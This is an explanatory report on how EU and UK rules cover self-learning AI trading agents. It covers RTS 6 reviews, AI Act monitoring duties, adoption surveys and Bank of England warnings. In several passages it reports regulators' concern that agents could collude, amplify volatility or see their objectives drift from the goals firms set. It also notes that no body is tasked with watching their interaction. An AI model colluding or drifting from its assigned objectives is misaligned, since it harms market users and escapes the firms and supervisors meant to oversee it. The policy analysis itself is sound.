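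Article 9 of RTS 6 requires firms to review and validate their trading algorithms, strategies and controls every year. The risk management function leads the review and senior management approves it. ESMA wants national supervisors to check how these reviews deal with AI. An agent that updates every night can go through about 250 versions between reviews, so the annual review is more useful for checking that the firm's alarm works than for checking the agent.

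RTS 6 also requires stress tests, but those under Article 10 measure capacity. A firm's systems must cope with twice the volume of messages and trades they handled in the previous six months. An agent could pass these tests easily and still have learned a strategy that makes a crash worse.

The duties to test, monitor and review are binding law, but ESMA's briefing, including its warning about small recalibrations, is non-binding guidance. Firms that buy an algorithm from a supplier remain fully responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

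The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, deals more directly with systems that keep learning. For high-risk systems of this kind, Article 15 requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, which means that providers must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life.

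Neither article currently covers ordinary trading agents because, according to ESMA, the Act does not class algorithmic trading as high-risk. The EU reviews the list of high-risk uses every year, so that could change. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A trading system that deals directly with people may still have to tell them it is an AI.

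Britain similarly relies on existing powers. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, is not asking for new powers over AI for now. The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. A crash caused by an agent would presumably count, but a gradual change, such as a spread that widens by a hundredth of a cent a day, never produces an incident to report.

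### How far firms use trading agents

The urgency of monitoring depends on how many firms let agents trade. The best recent evidence for Britain is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA and published in October. Of the 196 firms that answered, 86 per cent used AI. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that 80 per cent had deployed AI agents, but only 2 per cent had deployed any with broad autonomy. Most agents recommended actions for people to carry out. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10 per cent of firms expected agents to execute trades, start payments or make similar high-impact decisions.

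Legal 500 points out that the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses and describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. Two per cent of that sample is about two firms, though they could have a disproportionate effect if they were large market makers.

Figures from elsewhere look higher, mainly because they count different things. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey which found that 52 per cent of finance firms were using agentic AI. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* describes what appears to be the same survey, but says that over half were experimenting with agents and about 21 per cent had gone beyond pilots. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！* reports that Hong Kong's securities regulator found that 30 per cent of the institutions it surveyed used agentic AI and another 25 per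 cent were running pilots. Their uses included some activities related to trading.

None of these figures separates agents that keep learning from agents that start afresh each day. They may also leave out older adaptive programs, since a firm might not describe a market-making model that retrains every night as an AI agent. The surveys suggest that few firms let language-model agents trade on their own, but they don't show how many trading strategies could drift.

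### What the Bank of England has said

The Bank of England has said more about trading agents than most central banks, and its views have shifted with the technology. In May 2024, Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the British financial system, warned that "deep trading agents" could collude or make markets more volatile, as Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports. In October 2025, he told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, according to Commons' *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

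By April 2026 the parliamentary committee that oversees the Bank of England had accused it of waiting to see what would happen. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected the charge and said it was running simulations, focused on herding that could make sell-offs worse. The Financial Policy Committee also discussed AI that month, but the conclusion its member Sarah Breeden later cited concerned a different danger, the rapid growth of debt to pay for AI infrastructure.

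In June, Breeden (2026), the deputy governor for financial stability, warned in *Agents of change* that agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drift from the original goals. She asked whether markets need guardrails that could limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not announce such a rule, but listed it as one of several possibilities for research, along with building public policy goals into agents' objectives. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements' innovation hub and Germany's central bank to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

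A market-wide stop would be useful in a sudden crash. It would not help with a slow rise in spreads, and someone would have to choose a trigger that rarely stops a healthy market. Unless firms used the pause to change or reset their agents, the agents would resume trading with the strategies that had caused the crash, and perhaps with new behavior learned from it.

Hall returned to the subject in November and said that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month, the Bank of England said in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control individual agents and how they interact. The Bank judged in the same report that the British financial system had been resilient, and the report's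 summary did not attribute any market disruption to trading agents.

### Who has to watch the interaction between firms

Several bodies share responsibility for how agents interact. Each firm must monitor its own algorithms. Exchanges must keep trading orderly in their own markets and can already halt it after a sharp price move. Supervisors look for manipulation and check that firms follow the rules, and central banks look for threats to the whole financial system. Any of them might notice learning agents at different firms changing one another's strategies, but neither ESMA's briefing nor Breeden's speech gives anyone the specific task of measuring this.

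Breeden said that the question has widened from whether firms use their models well to whether the system can observe and contain what the models do together. Central banks have begun to study this in simulations, including a mutual-fund experiment that the European Central Bank published, but simulations don't monitor the agents trading in real markets.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to monitor how agents interact. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them once they are on the market and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. Even if the EU classed trading agents as high-risk, their providers normally can't see other firms' orders. A supervisor that wanted to track how similar orders are across firms would have to collect the data itself.
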